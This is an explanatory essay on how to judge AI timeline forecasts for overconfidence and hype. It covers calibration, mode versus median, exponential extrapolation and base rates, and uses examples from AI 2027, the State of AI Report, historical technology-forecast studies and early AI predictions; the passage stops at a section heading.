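# Hype and Overconfidence in AI Timeline Forecasts: How to Assess Predictions of Exponential Progress

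## What an AI timeline forecast says, and what makes it overconfident or hype

An AI timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability, sometimes with probabilities attached. Heads of AI companies, researchers, investors and professional forecasters all publish these forecasts. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Others concern something narrower, such as the automation of programming inside an AI company. Investors, regulators and people choosing a career act on the predicted dates. These dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters weigh the evidence differently and partly because they use the same term for different events.

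Critics of AI timeline forecasts tend to call them overconfident or hype. A forecast is overconfident if its probabilities are too extreme, or its ranges too narrow, for the evidence the forecaster has. This applies to forecasts of slow progress as well as fast. Hype is a claim that goes beyond its evidence and that people spread because it attracts money, attention or support. Both are different from being wrong, since an overconfident or hyped forecast can still come true.

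### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has an event, a date, a probability, any conditions, and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for judging it true or false. Most public statements lack some of these. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* collects three well-known ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI declared in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", which is a claim about know-how and has no date. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, which gives a date range, but "probably" is vague. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. "Quite likely" could mean 60% or 90%, and the event is described with a metaphor.

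Small differences in the wording of a predicted event can move its date by years. A reader commenting on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* complained about a forecast of Nobel-level AI for late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast sounds like it is about Nobel-level discoveries, which take years of work, but according to the reader, the forecasters meant only that AI could do tasks that a laureate finishes in hours or days.

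The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that this will take less than one year, a 50% chance that it will take less than four, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. People could still disagree about what counts as "obviously smarter", but the forecast is specific enough for them to identify what they disagree about.

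Conditions are easy to overlook. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) hold only if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so a long enough pause would leave them untested. That is a live possibility, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their research in 2026, as Benaich (2026) recounts in *State of AI Report 2026*. A condition can also hide inside a headline number. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute has a median date of 2050 for AGI, but Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), notes that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gives 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (The sum is rough, because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly.)

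Resolution criteria matter most when a forecast comes due. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), from Planned Obsolescence, revisits the forecaster's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later, the forecaster thought events had clearly refuted the prediction, but on checking found the matter more ambiguous. A good precaution is to state beforehand what evidence would change each verdict, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does in grading a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to call.

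### The most likely year and the median

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2029. The forecaster also sees a 70% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. All three statements describe the same forecast, so a headline writer can choose the most striking one.

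In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gives the figures in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Several newspapers then reported a delay by comparing the old mode with a new model's output, and some wrote as if the group had been sure of 2027.

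The newspapers' figure was not a median either. It came from running the model once with every input at Lifland's median value, which can give a noticeably different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs. If one compares median with median, and reads a bare year as the middle of that year, Kokotajlo moved by about two and a half years and Lifland by about three and a half. The group has a fair complaint, though a title with a single year in it did invite the mistake. (2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began drafting in January 2024.)

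A scenario also differs from a forecast in that it includes details its writers consider unlikely. On AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, Lifland explained that the team chose what it thought most likely for the main points and then had to fill in details it knew were individually unlikely. Even if ten independent details were each 70% likely, all ten would come true less than 3% of the time. A wrong detail is therefore only weak evidence against a scenario's general course, and readers shouldn't find that course more likely because the details are vivid.

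### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. You can check it by collecting forecasts that someone made at the same probability and counting how many came true.

If a well-calibrated forecaster makes ten forecasts at 90%, nine will come true on average, but the number will vary by chance. All ten will come true 35% of the time, exactly nine 39% and exactly eight 19%. Seven or fewer will come true only 7% of the time, and five or fewer about once in 600. Eight out of ten is therefore consistent with good calibration, seven is a reason to look harder, and five is strong evidence that the forecaster's "90%" forecasts come true far less than 90% of the time. Similarly, about eight of ten ranges given at 80% confidence should contain the true value.

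These sums assume that the ten events are independent, but events in AI forecasts rarely are. One unexpected advance can make ten cautious forecasts fail together, in which case the ten failures reflect a single mistake. One forecast about AGI also reveals little about a forecaster's calibration, because it resolves only once. Readers can instead check the forecaster's record on smaller questions that resolve sooner.

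Good calibration is also not enough, because someone who only ever predicts that nothing unusual will happen next year can be very well calibrated and still make useless forecasts.

### Three different faults

An AI timeline forecast can give a date that is too early, give a range that is too narrow, or make a claim stronger than the speaker's own evidence supports. People confuse these faults, usually by calling them all hype. We can separate them by looking at cases where one occurs without another.

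A forecast can miss the date by decades without being overconfident. In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI (AI with an economic effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) roughly a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He has since written that he badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and his median for AGI is now decades earlier. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, his 2021 median will have been 25 years too late, but he had given about a 10% chance to its arriving by then. Suppose another forecaster puts 95% probability on AGI arriving between 2028 and 2030, and it arrives in 2031. The central guess was only two years off, which is good by the field's standards, but the range was too narrow.

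Many sincere researchers are overconfident without engaging in hype. One might extend a graph, conclude that AGI will arrive by 2028 with 95% probability, tell colleagues exactly that, and cash in a pension because of it. She has misjudged how much a graph can support, but she reports what she believes and gains nothing by it. A promoter who privately puts the chance at 30% but tells investors that AGI will arrive by 2028 is engaging in hype, even if his estimate is well calibrated, because he claims more certainty than he has.

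A forecast can be hype even if it comes true. Suppose a promoter confidently predicts AGI by a certain date when his evidence supports only a 30% chance. If AGI arrives on that date, the date was not too early, but the pitch was still hype because he claimed more certainty than his evidence supported. Events with a 30% chance happen quite often, so judging forecasters by single outcomes rewards whoever was most confident in what happened, whether or not the evidence justified it.

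Hype can also come from the way others report a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues published a most likely date and stated a good deal of uncertainty around it, but some newspapers reported it as a confident prediction. To judge whether a forecaster is hyping, a reader has to check the forecaster's own words.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

Many timeline forecasts extend a trend in which some quantity grows exponentially, meaning it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If the quantity starts at Q and doubles every d months (its doubling time), then after t months it is Q × 2^(t/d).

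Here is a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months:

| Year | Value | Increase over the year | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 192 | 2.4 |

On an ordinary chart, the values look almost flat at first and then rise steeply. The last column rises by 0.6 each year, which is why exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it. The straight line makes it easy to see whether the pace is steady or changing. It also makes extending the trend look safer than it is, because a small error in the slope puts the forecast off by a large factor after a few years.

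For example, akimakimov's newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* compares two AI models, released 56 days apart, by the length of task each could complete, which rose from 394 to 870 minutes. The newsletter derives a "local doubling time" of 49 days and suggests a specific breakthrough at one company. The arithmetic is correct, but the models came from different companies, and any two points lie on some exponential. The same newsletter puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 100 days. Over a year, doubling every 100 days multiplies task length by about 13, while doubling every 49 days multiplies it by about 175, and the evidence for the faster rate is a single pair of measurements.

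Smaller revisions also matter. When the AI Futures Project shortened its estimated doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lee attributes these shifts to the new estimate.

Much of the data for such trends comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Once the top scores have no room to rise, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure progress.

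### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

New results arrive every week, and a reader needs some way to decide how far each should move a forecast. Bayes' rule does this, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the chance of rain today is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Your neighbour, who always checks the weather forecast, leaves the house with an umbrella. She carries one on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is about a 67% chance of rain. If she carried the umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1, and seeing it would not change the odds.

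If a promoter would announce AGI within three years whether or not it was near, his announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence that AGI is near, however sure he sounds. Ten newspapers carrying the same press release count as one observation, so multiplying by its likelihood ratio ten times would be a mistake.

### "AGI 2027"

The *State of AI Report* is an annual survey by Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them publicly, which few forecasters do. The 2026 edition, published in October, contains nine predictions. Eight describe an event, such as a US state passing a law that requires businesses to accept cancellations from consumers' AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf). The full text of the ninth is "AGI 2027," as listed in State of AI Report's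 *AI predictions for 2027*.

It has a date and no definition, probability, condition or criterion. The omission is odd, because the State of AI Report's own rules call for "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". Its grades for the ten predictions of 2025 show what those rules can do:

| Prediction made in 2025 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A major lab returns to open models to please the US administration | Hit | Several companies released open models or committed to them |
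| A Chinese lab overtakes US labs on a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 came first on one web-development ranking |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | No broad agreement on the discoveries' significance |
| An AI-driven attack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | Partial | The Security Council took up AI risks, but no attack prompted it |
| A film made with AI wins acclaim and sparks backlash | Partial | Backlash, but no proof of broad acclaim |
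| Opposition to data centres sways US elections | Partial | A campaign issue; results not yet in |
| The Supreme Court strikes down a Trump order banning state AI laws | Partial | An order, but no such ruling |
| A retailer makes over 5% of online sales through AI agents, and agent advertising reaches $5 billion | Miss | No evidence for either figure |
| A game generated by AI in real time tops Twitch for the year | Miss | None in the top five |
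| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign-policy doctrine | Miss | No country adopted one |

That makes two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partials count as misses, 70% if they count as hits, and 45% if they get half credit. The State of AI Report advises treating partials "with appropriate suspicion", and some deserve it. For example, an older prediction that regulators would investigate a generative-AI media company over the 2024 US election earned a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." However, *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, an outside review of the previous edition, called that edition's self-assigned score of five out of ten "tough but fair" and said Benaich could have got away with claiming seven.

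The report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with a strict hit rate of 48%. This doesn't show whether Benaich is overconfident, because the predictions carry no probabilities. The same hit rate would show excellent calibration if Benaich had given each prediction a 50% chance, but severe overconfidence if the stated chance had been 90%.

Lee sorted the nine new predictions by how easily an outsider could grade them from public information a year later. Four are easy to grade, two depend on whether companies disclose incidents, two depend on who does the measuring, and "AGI 2027" cannot be graded at all. At the end of 2027, one person could say that AGI has arrived and another that it is far off, and both claims would fit the prediction's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, asked its panel about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals across non-physical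 work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's date of 2050 is 23 years later than Benaich's 2027, but how much of that gap reflects disagreement about AI and how much reflects different definitions of AGI can't be determined from the published wording.

Readers fill in what a forecast leaves unstated. The Hong Kong outlet etnet wrote in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* that the report predicts, in a tone of great certainty, that AI will surpass the broad level of human intelligence in 2027. Etnet added both the certainty and the definition.

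Lee offers two defences of the bare prediction. The first is that it may be a flourish for the report's tenth year, in which case judging it by a marking scheme may be excessive. This is plausible, but accepting it means accepting that the prediction is not a forecast. The second is that leaving out the definition could be honest, since stricter definitions give later dates. This defence fails because a forecaster who thinks the date depends on the definition can publish two definitions with a date for each.

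## How often long-range technology forecasts have come true

Most published dates for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can grade them yet, but readers can look at how older technology forecasts turned out. Forecasters call the share of similar forecasts that came true a base rate, and the set of past cases behind it a reference class. Several researchers have graded old technology forecasts, and the share they found came true ranges from under 10% to almost 90%. Much of that spread comes from how they chose and graded the forecasts.

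### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge whether each one had arrived.

According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), judges independently scored each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant something that might still happen. About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

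About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. The judges gave some of their best scores to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright explains the gap by noting that in 1967 the technologies behind computing and communications already had a sustained record of rising capability and falling cost. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends today, which is sensible but easier to do in hindsight. Kay (1998) points out in *The future is not what it used to be* that anyone who had extrapolated the pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one area where they would have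 expected too little.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that responsible people considered each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, or only that they gave most of them a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book, which contains 25 "less likely" innovations. For these, Kahn and Wiener suggested "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have put everything on the main list above 83%, and only 45% came true. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70–80% of the time. (In Kahn and Wiener's defence, they also wrote that they were not trying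 to predict any particular aspect of the future.)

### Larger samples

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as accurate if its date was off by no more than 30% of the number of years it looked ahead. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would be accurate if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were accurate, but only 14% of longer ones were.

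Mullins, one of the team, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Researchers could verify 435 of them, of which 152 (35%) passed the 30% test. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) passed.

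Forecasts that extended numerical trends passed 48% of the time, while those based on expert opinion passed 16% of the time. Longer forecasts did no worse than shorter ones, unlike in the earlier study. But the percentage window makes it easier for long forecasts to pass, because a 30-year forecast can be off by nine years in either direction and a ten-year forecast by only three.

An uninformed guess would pass about 21% of the time, and experts scored below that. The statistical test failed to show that experts were worse than guessing, but that doesn't show they were better, so Mullins's conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess doesn't follow for expert opinion.

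Military forecasts did much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts of what would exist by 2020, from sources that included a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies (sensors, electronic warfare and command systems) again did better than the rest, averaging 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

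The technology blogger Dan Luu found far lower accuracy rates when he graded well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. He counted a prediction as correct only if it came true as written. He could not score several futurists because their predictions were too vague or mostly about the distant future. Of those he could score, the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% (4 out of 59) and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

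Luu also looked at people outside the list. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions, mostly about the following five to ten years. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets. Luu thinks Yegge did well because he knew his subject in depth, whereas the futurists applied a few big ideas, such as exponential progress, to everything. This is plausible, but Luu picked the accurate forecasters from memory because he already thought they were accurate, so their scores don't show how well people with deep knowledge usually do.

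### Why the figures differ

Predicting that something will happen is easier than predicting when. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins analysed statistically, 236 (56%) were of events with a recorded date of arrival, but only 152 (36%) were of events that arrived within the allowed window. The other 84 events arrived outside it, some of them too early. Events predicted by experts that did happen came, on average, about six years earlier than predicted.

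Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues report the same for their sample. But researchers can only measure the timing error of an event that has happened. The comparison therefore excludes the remaining 187 of Mullins's forecasts, many of which probably gave dates that were too early. Neither study rules out a bias towards early dates among forecasters as a whole.

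Graders also differ in how generous they are. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong graded a separate set of 105 Kurzweil predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale. Some readers concluded that 12% of the predictions were true, because 12% of all the votes were for "true". Luu instead averaged the votes for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 came out as "true".

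In Kott and Perconti's study, how accurate the forecasts look depends on the measure. Their average score was 0.76, but 81% were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. The last figure may be the one a research manager needs when deciding what to fund. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. But knowing that people are still working on a technology doesn't help much in predicting when it will arrive.

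Vague forecasts cause problems whether graders keep them or drop them. Mullins gives the example of a 1964 forecast that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942, so the researchers suspected that they had misread the forecast. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and turned hedged ones into plain assertions. If a forecaster had written that a weapon was possible given enough progress, they graded the claim that it would exist. Their overall score therefore leaves out vague forecasts and includes some claims that are bolder than what the forecasters wrote.

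The success rate also depends on which forecasts are chosen. Under the same 30% rule, 14% of long-range technology forecasts passed in the study by Fye and colleagues, and 37% passed in Mullins's. The two studies used different documents, and Open Philanthropy had picked Mullins's partly for their analytical rigour. People also tend to remember and repeat the successes. As Luu notes, a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 correct predictions to advertise.

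Some forecasts are easier than others. Caplan mostly bets against people who have made wild claims, which is a good way to win bets but rarely identifies a major change before it is obvious. Hit rates also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone having forecast them. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study and of others like it. By these methods, someone who forecast nothing would have made no errors, despite having missed every new technology.

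### Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study and reviewed the others for Open Philanthropy. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them, for seven reasons.

Some long-range forecasts are worded too imprecisely to grade. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 might mean a machine that only passes IQ tests, or one that beats people at chess. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clear enough to grade. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. Mullins's researchers had to do some guesswork on a forecast that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, because their sources had no figures for that exact year.

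Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so in most cases nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend. Kahn and Wiener's 45% would be impressive if informed people in 1967 had expected only ten of the innovations, but poor if they had expected eighty. Muehlhauser doesn't find Fye and Mullins's random-guess baselines convincing.

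Most of the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since usually no one planned to check their work. The studies also can't show why some forecasts did better, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random. In Mullins's data, for instance, trend-based forecasts did better than expert opinion, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, so the difference might be due to the topics RAND chose.

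Muehlhauser's last reason is that old results may not carry over to new forecasters, who ask different questions and have different training. He thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political forecasts avoid most of the other problems, because Tetlock set precise questions with fixed answers. But the forecasts that Tetlock called "long-term" were mostly for three to five years ahead. According to Muehlhauser, accuracy was lower for forecasts further ahead, but it fell by less than he had assumed. People often cite the studies as showing that accuracy falls towards chance after five years.

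These are good reasons to distrust any single percentage. They weaken the finding that computing forecasts come true more often than others less, because Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found it using different judges and rules. It is unclear whether computing is more predictable or people made easier forecasts about it. Fye and colleagues couldn't explain the difference from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious".

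### The base-rate argument

A sceptic might use this record against a forecast about AI as follows:

1. Most bold technology forecasts fail.
2. This AI forecast is a bold technology forecast.
3. So this AI forecast will probably fail.

The first premise is fairly well supported if "fail" means missing the stated date. Most of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed, as did 63% of Mullins's technology forecasts and over 90% of the futurists' predictions that Luu scored. The military forecasts are an exception. None of these studies sorted forecasts by boldness, but Luu noticed that Kurzweil's few correct predictions tended to be boring, such as the prediction that there would be no giant economic collapse.

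Even if both premises are true, a forecast that "will probably fail" could fail because the event comes earlier than predicted, rather than later.

The second premise causes more difficulty because an AI forecast belongs to other classes besides technology forecasts, and each has its own base rate. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. For example, a made-up forecast that by the end of 2036 an AI system will be able to do any desk job as well as an experienced professional fits at least three classes.

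If we treat it as a technology forecast like any other, Mullins's figure of 37% is a reasonable starting point.

We could instead class an AI forecast with forecasts about computing, because AI runs on computers and the people who make AI forecasts usually point to steady trends in computing power or test scores. Albright's result then suggests starting with about an 80% chance that the forecast will come true.

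We could also class the forecast as one about a wholly new capability, since no machine has ever been able to do every desk job. None of the studies has a clean count for this class. The best substitute is the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample, of which 10 out of 61 (16%) passed. It is a rough one, because the sample is small and includes the forecast about the rocket weapon that already existed. Predictions of human-level AI, which go back to the 1950s, would be a closer match but a smaller class.

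The choice of class therefore moves the starting probability from 16% to 80%. The odds go from about 1:5 to 4:1, the same change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 would produce. A sceptic and an enthusiast could both say they are following the base rate and be this far apart before looking at any evidence about AI. Averaging the three figures gives 44%, but there is no good reason to weight them equally.

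One way to choose is to check how much of the forecast the trend covers. Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. Similarly, someone can be right that AI test scores will keep rising and wrong about which jobs AI will then be able to do.

The computing class is still relevant because Albright's list included uses of computers as well as improvements in them. But "pervasive business use of computers" extended something businesses were already doing in 1967, so the 80% figure fits an AI forecast better when more of the predicted ability already exists. If AI could already do nine-tenths of desk jobs well, a forecast about the last tenth would be more like Kahn and Wiener's forecast of business computers than their forecast of human hibernation. If it could do only a few of those jobs, the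 lower figures would be a better starting point.

### From a starting point to a forecast

Muehlhauser notes that it is often best to start a forecast from a base rate when one is available. The forecaster should then adjust it for what is known about the particular case. This table shows what happens to the three starting points when the forecaster sees weak evidence in favour, with a likelihood ratio of 2, or strong evidence, with a ratio of 20:

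| Reference class | Base rate | After weak evidence | After strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly new capabilities | 16% | 28% | 80% |
| Technology in general | 37% | 54% | 92% |
| Computing and communications | 80% | 89% | 99% |

When the evidence is weak, the answer still depends mostly on the reference class. If a pundit gives a date for AGI and no argument, a reader has little to go on except the base rate. Strong evidence for the forecast leads to a high probability even from the lowest starting point, and strong evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 20, would lower the 80% to 17%.

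A base rate can't outweigh strong specific evidence. In 1999, someone wondering whether businesses would make pervasive use of computers by 2000 could have learned much more from visiting a few offices than from the 45% hit rate for Kahn and Wiener's list as a whole. Likewise, if most technology forecasts fail, that is a reason to start with a low probability for an AI forecast, but not a reason to dismiss tests showing that the systems already do much of the work.

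The forecaster must not use the same evidence twice. If someone picks the computing class because AI has improved steadily for years, the 80% already reflects that improvement, so they shouldn't raise the figure to 89% or 99% because of the same trend. Any increase has to come from evidence that didn't inform the choice of class, such as a new test of whether AI can do the jobs in question.

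## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to the 2010s

Researchers have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. These predictions are the closest precedent for today's AGI forecasts, and people often cite the early failures to dismiss newer forecasts. But at least one of the most quoted predictions may have been invented, and a well-known finding about the predictions as a group came from a misread spreadsheet.

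### Simon, Minsky and Good

In November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with his colleague Allen Newell, to a society of operations researchers. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), makes four predictions for the next ten years. The first is that a computer will hold the world chess title, provided that the rules allow it to compete. Simon and Newell also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem, and to write music that critics would value. They expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

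The chess prediction came true thirty years late. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on vastly more powerful hardware than existed in 1957. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* points out that the match was not for the world title, so a strict grader could still object. The theorem also came long after 1967, and psychologists never adopted programs as the usual form for their theories. The music prediction is hard to grade because Simon said in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions aesthetically interesting.

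In 1960 Simon predicted more broadly that within two decades machines would be able to do every job a person can. By 1980 no machine was close. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such quotations to their sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, doubts that Simon clearly meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face services. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have it in some jobs even if machines are better at every job. The passage clarifies what Simon expected to happen to employment, but his technical prediction was still wrong.

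Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the "problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was predicting a solution by the 1990s, but the problem was still unsolved then. He had been more careful in 1961, when he said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. This had not happened when Minsky died in 2016, but the 1961 prediction can't be proved wrong because he said that it "may" happen, not that it would.

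The boldest prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the journalist, Brad Darrach. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that a robot could travel about the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

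The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines could take over the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. He was right to give ranges in 1959 and 1970, but both were too narrow.

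### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for RAND. He argued that human thinking involves three abilities that digital programs lack: staying dimly aware of things outside one's focus, telling essential features from accidental ones, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and thought that two of them depended on these abilities. Significant progress on those two, he wrote, would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and the human brain was the only existing example.

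In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh credit Dreyfus with foreseeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that decent chess programs were a long way off, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. They also think he was often right for the right reasons, which is impressive for someone with no background in AI.

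Dreyfus's mistake was to treat the limits of 1960s programs as limits of digital computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nobody could yet do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. Armstrong and colleagues note that by 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) lists four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski judged that by May 2024 neural networks outperformed humans in all of them except problem solving, where AI has since improved a good deal.

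One can defend Dreyfus by reading him more narrowly. Muehlhauser points out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. Neural networks work differently from those methods, so the narrower claim holds up well. But it doesn't help predict how soon someone might find better methods. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert made the related complaint that Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm would do something and took this as a reason to think that no algorithm could.

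### Armstrong and Sotala's database

A few famous quotations can't show how forecasters did in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, and if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's answer. When someone predicted only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He made judgement calls about phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a date thirty years away or a range with its midpoint fifteen years away.

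This coding discards the forecasters' uncertainty. In 1977, for example, the AI pioneer John McCarthy said human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint rule would turn that range into a single date, 2229.

One often-repeated finding of the paper is that predicted dates cluster about 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) labelled "non-expert". A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. The data don't show whether forecasters have this motive. They are evidence against a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

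Armstrong and Sotala also found that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts', and that both were indistinguishable from the 15 predictions that had already failed. They saw no sign that experts added anything.

### The spreadsheet error

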